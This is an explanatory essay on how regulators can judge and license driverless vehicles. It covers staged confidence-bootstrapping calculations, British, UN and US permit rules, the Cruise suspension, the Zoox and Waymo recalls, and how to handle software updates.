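*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests assessing new airliners in stages. Aircraft of the Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights, but a new type might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. That is too few to support a prediction about the type's whole life, though it may be enough for one about the first six months, when few aircraft will be flying. Six months without a failure then provide evidence for a prediction about the next six, when the fleet will be larger.

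*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) turns this idea into a method for driverless vehicles. The assessor supplies one number, P, the prior confidence that the vehicle has no design fault that could cause a mishap. The method then assumes the least favourable belief consistent with P, as other conservative Bayesian calculations do.

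Suppose the fleet has completed some amount of operation without a mishap, and the authority is considering k times as much again. If a faulty vehicle had a chance s of getting through the record so far, the confidence that the next period will also pass without a mishap is

[P + (1 − P)sᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)s]

The method uses the value of s that makes the confidence smallest, which is about 0.7 when P is 92% and k is 5. A fault with this value has a 70% chance of staying hidden during the record and more than an 80% chance of appearing in the next period, which is five times as long. The confidence is still 95%, so a fleet with 100 clean vehicle-months could run for another 500.

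The table gives the prior confidence an assessor needs to reach 95% confidence in the next period. The last two columns convert the result into calendar time.

| Prior confidence needed | Further operation, as a multiple of the clean record | What one clean year covers if the fleet stays the same size | What it covers if vehicles join at a steady rate from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 1 | 1 year | 5 months |
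| 90% | 3 | 3 years | 12 months |
| 92% | 5 | 5 years | 17 months |
| 93% | 10 | 10 years | 28 months |

A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If vehicles join at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the fleet reaches six times its first year's operation after √6 (about 2.45) years.

Expanding a fleet suddenly can sharply shorten the period of future operation that its safety record supports. In one example, five industrial vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which supports running the same five for ten more years. If the factory then starts adding ten vehicles a month, the same record supports only about ten months of operation. Adding three a month for the first year, and ten a month after that, keeps the period above 15 months. An authority can therefore control how long the existing evidence remains sufficient by limiting the size of the fleet.

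Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to have much confidence that the software in ordinary cars is faultless. They suggest an approximation for the first test fleet. If an assessor is 80% confident that accidents happen at most once per 100 million kilometres, and wants 90% confidence that the next period will be safe, the fleet can drive three times as much as it has already driven without an accident. For example, one car could run for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine cars for a month. If there were no accidents, those 13 vehicle-months would allow another 39, or just over four months for the nine cars.

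Most of the confidence still comes from the prior. An assessor who starts at 92% is already at least 92% confident that the fleet will never have a mishap, and the clean record adds only three percentage points for the next period. With a slower rollout, the smaller fleet will have fewer further mishaps before someone can stop it, although the chance that a fault exists remains 8%. Limiting mishaps this way is important when several cars can make the same mistake at once, as Waymo's did in freeway construction zones.

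A single accident would reduce the confidence to zero, because it proves that a fault exists. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable for an early fleet. If the target is one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a strong warning. But a large fleet of acceptably safe cars will eventually have accidents, and the method cannot yet handle them. It also assumes that the vehicles and their conditions stay the same, which is plausible for a truck in a mine but not for a robotaxi that is updated frequently.

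### What current rules ask for

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver. The government intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027 and is allowing small pilots first. The official guidance *Automated passenger service permits* (2026) gives two agencies separate roles. The Vehicle Certification Agency judges whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and in which conditions. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency grants the passenger permit, monitors the service, and can vary, suspend or withdraw the permit.

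According to *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, the government's guidance for emergency services, a pilot applicant must provide evidence on the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operator. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Piloting of Self-Driving Vehicles* adds that assessors examine the driving system's capability, cyber security and software updating, and how the service is managed. A developer could include a formal proof in the safety case, but none of these headings requires one.

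Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations* reports that the permits last at most five years, and about 12 to 18 months for the first pilots. A taxi-like service also needs the consent of the local licensing authority, and the law treats six weeks of silence as consent. The local authority does not have to judge whether the car can drive, so this rule is less alarming than it would be in a safety assessment.

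London's first robotaxi service has not used the staged permit process for driverless vehicles. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that Uber and the British developer Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September under ordinary private-hire licences, which require a licensed driver who is ready to intervene and remains legally responsible. No operator in London had completed the first stage of the permit process. EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) reports that the cars still carried drivers on 1 November.

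The service can build up a record, but only of a car with an attentive driver. That record provides little evidence about failures the driver prevented unless the company simulates what would have happened if the driver had not intervened. In *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), the London Assembly Transport Committee is unconvinced that safety results from American cities will carry over to London's complex roads. The difference between Waymo's results in San Francisco and Phoenix lends that doubt some support. The committee also wants the city's transport authority to issue permits and limit fleet sizes, which would give the authority the control that bootstrapping requires.

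UN vehicle regulations work through type approval, in which an authority examines a model before manufacturers may sell it. Regulation 157 states one of its requirements precisely enough for a proof. If another car cuts in while the automated car is closing on it at v metres per second, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever the time to impact exceeds

v/12 + 0.35 seconds

At 10 metres per second, that is about 1.2 seconds. Further conditions specify how visible the other car's movement must be. An engineer could prove that a controller satisfies this rule under stated assumptions about braking and sensing, but the regulation relies on audits and physical tests. *From Virtual Environments to Real-World Trials* (2026) calls the existing UN rules a critical step that needs further development for higher levels of automation.

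In January 2026 a UN working party approved a broader draft regulation for automated driving systems and sent it forward for a vote in June. Under the draft, a manufacturer presents a safety case, auditors examine the case and the company's safety management, authorities test the vehicle on tracks and roads, and the manufacturer reports on the vehicle's performance in service. The procedure thus combines experiments and field evidence. Manufacturers may also submit formal proofs but don't have to.

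American federal law has no equivalent approval for driving software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment and crash standards, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates defects afterwards. Amazon's Zoox needed special permission because its robotaxi has no steering wheel. NHTSA first allowed the robotaxi to operate as a demonstration, and Zoox offered free rides in Las Vegas and San Francisco. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the agency cleared Zoox to charge for rides, subject to state and local approval.

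This permission was granted in stages, but how much evidence the first stage supplied is less clear. The safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety complained that Zoox had offered promises without data. To learn from a first stage, a regulator must also require companies to report their mileage, which most do not do, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. Another state agency licenses passenger services. An applicant for deployment describes the vehicle's operating domain, tests, mileage and collisions, and certifies that it considers the vehicle safe. Rules that the DMV proposed in 2025 would require a safety case and, for ordinary vehicles, 50,000 miles of testing at each stage. They would also let the DMV restrict a fleet's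 size, location or speed without suspending it. By the zero-failure rule, 50,000 miles without a failure rule out only failures more frequent than about one per 17,000 miles, which isn't enough to show that a system is safe.

| Rules | Formal proof | Controlled experiments | Field evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| British pilots | Accepted within a safety case | Expected as evidence of driving capability | Monitored under a temporary permit |
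| UN draft | Accepted within a safety case | Required on tracks and roads | Required after approval |
| US federal | No role in routine approval | Manufacturers certify compliance with equipment and crash standards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |
| California | Not required | Developer reports its own tests | Test mileage and collisions before deployment, reports afterwards |

Formal proof counts for more in older industries. The European railway software standard EN 50128 highly recommends formal methods for the most safety-critical functions, and the aviation supplement DO-333 lets developers use formal analysis in place of some tests. Regulators also differ on statistical evidence. Bishop and colleagues observe that Western aviation regulators require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours but, for software, accept good development practice instead of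 a statistical demonstration. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing.

### The suspension of Cruise

In August 2023 California allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to run a paid driverless service throughout San Francisco at all hours. A week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine. The DMV asked the company to halve its fleet while it investigated, and Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

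On the evening of 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She suffered serious injuries.

Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video that Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had then moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had intended to rely on the video to show what happened, that connection problems had probably disrupted the video in some meetings, and that the employees had failed to point out the dragging.

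On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public, because they might respond to an injured pedestrian in a way that made the injury worse, and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States two days later and never resumed its driverless service in California.

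The DMV did not rely on a crash rate, which would have given it little information. Cruise later estimated that, without a repair, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At the estimated rates, the chance of such a crash by then was only 5% to 39%, so a record without one would have been weak evidence that the fault was absent.

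The video was much more informative because it showed how the car behaved after the impact. An engineering review found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to pull over. Pulling over is a sensible response to many minor collisions, but a test that stopped at the moment of impact would not have examined that response. In November Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles so that they would stay where they were after a similar crash.

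The second reason for the suspension was that the DMV had reason to doubt that Cruise would report what happened, and a staged licence depends on the developer doing so. Federal regulators later fined Cruise $1.5 million for failing to report the crash fully. An authority could rely less on developers' reports by requiring complete recordings of every injury to be sent directly to its own investigators within a fixed time.

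### A recall without a suspension

A recall can correct a fault while the licence stays in force. In August 2025 a Zoox robotaxi made a wide turn, crossed partly into the opposing lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. Zoox searched its records and by 5 December had found 62 cases in which its cars crossed the centre line near a junction or blocked a crossing, none of which had caused a collision. Later that month it recalled the software on 332 vehicles.

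Here the field evidence worked as intended. One odd manoeuvre led to a search that revealed a pattern, and Zoox repaired the fault before anyone was hurt. But Zoox both found the fault and judged its own repair, and Waymo's unsuccessful freeway repair shows the risk in that arrangement. The DMV responded to Waymo's failed repair with a narrower restriction than it had imposed on Cruise, removing freeways from the operating domain and leaving the rest of the service in place. That was probably the better response to a fault with a known location.

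### When the software keeps changing

An authority that demanded a new licence for every update would delay updates that fix faults as well as those that introduce them, but if it let every update through, the licence would soon cover a machine that nobody had examined. According to Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, assessors often either keep all the old operating evidence after a change or discard it. Many industries have a principle that a changed system must be no worse than the old one, but these principles don't specify how much of the old evidence still counts once a system has been judged no worse.

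UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing updates and to check whether a change affects a vehicle's approval. The ISO specification for automated driving adds technical steps. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025), the developer assesses a change's impact, runs regression tests to see whether old functions still work, and updates the safety case. Tate and colleagues warn that each change means double work, because engineers must make the change and then license the result again. For a machine that learns in service, they suggest tests at fixed intervals or whenever a run-time monitor detects unusual decisions. If the machine has got worse, its operators may be able to restore the version the authority first licensed.

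Under American medical regulation, a manufacturer can agree on changes with the FDA in advance. A law passed in December 2022 lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test each one, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though changes outside the plan may still need one.

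This approach suits a device such as IDx-DR. Its maker could propose to retrain the network for a new camera and release the result only if sensitivity and specificity stayed above fixed minimums on images graded by specialists. The maker would need fresh images from time to time, because repeatedly testing new versions on the same set gradually fits the software to that set.

The approach is harder to apply to a car, because driving has no comparably short list of correct answers. Under a change control plan, the new predictions behind Waymo's school bus failure might well have counted as a routine improvement. The agreed tests would have caught the fault only if one of them had kept a school bus stopped long enough for the car to drive on.

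A workable plan for cars would need strict boundaries between types of update. An update that only restricts the car, such as one that keeps it off flooded roads, could go out at once, provided the developer has checked that the restriction creates no new danger. An improvement to perception or prediction could go to a small part of the fleet after passing the agreed tests. A change that enlarges the operating domain or breaks an assumption in a proof would need the authority's approval. After a change, engineers can often rerun a proof within hours, whereas a field record takes as long to rebuild as it did to collect.

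The bootstrapping calculation gives a rough idea of how long the small rollout should last. Suppose a developer runs a new release on 5% of its fleet for four weeks without a mishap. That is as much operation as the whole fleet would complete in a fifth of a week. An assessor who was already 92% confident that the release had no dangerous fault could then allow five times as much, or one week with the whole fleet. If that week also passed without a mishap, the assessor could allow another six weeks.

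The first known case of a Waymo car illegally passing a school bus came about a week after the company deployed the faulty release widely. At that point, a developer with a staged plan would return most of the fleet to the previous version while engineers looked for the cause. Waymo's repair did not start reaching its cars until six weeks later.
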